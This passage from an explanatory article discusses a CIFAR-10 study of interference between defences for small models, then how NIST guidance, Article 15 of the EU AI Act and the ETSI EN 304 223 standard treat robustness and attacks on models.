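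Sharma and colleagues used only the CIFAR-10 images and one small network, so other components may behave differently. Some of the smaller effects could also be noise, because the team counted a change of more than 2% as interference but accepted differences of up to 3% as normal variation when it reproduced earlier results.

The study is still a good reason to retest a component after adding each defence. It also suggests an advantage of system-level measures such as limited queues and restricted permissions, which don't change the model's parameters and so can't undo the effects of adversarial training.

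### What standards and the law require

Three prominent documents address attacks on models, and none exempts a model simply because it is small. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST is voluntary guidance that describes attacks and the limits of known defences.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Developers may achieve robustness through backup systems and fail-safe plans, so the model itself doesn't have to be robust. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for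 AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act's requirements therefore depend on what a system is for. Article 15 can apply to a tiny model that helps decide who gets a loan, but it does not apply to an ordinary spam filter. Road-sign readers in cars mostly fall under separate vehicle safety rules.

Organisations that follow ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for the security of AI models and systems, assess threats, protect their models and data, check their suppliers, test before release and monitor the system in use. The standard excludes systems built only for academic research, but it covers a one-megabyte model in a commercial mail filter.
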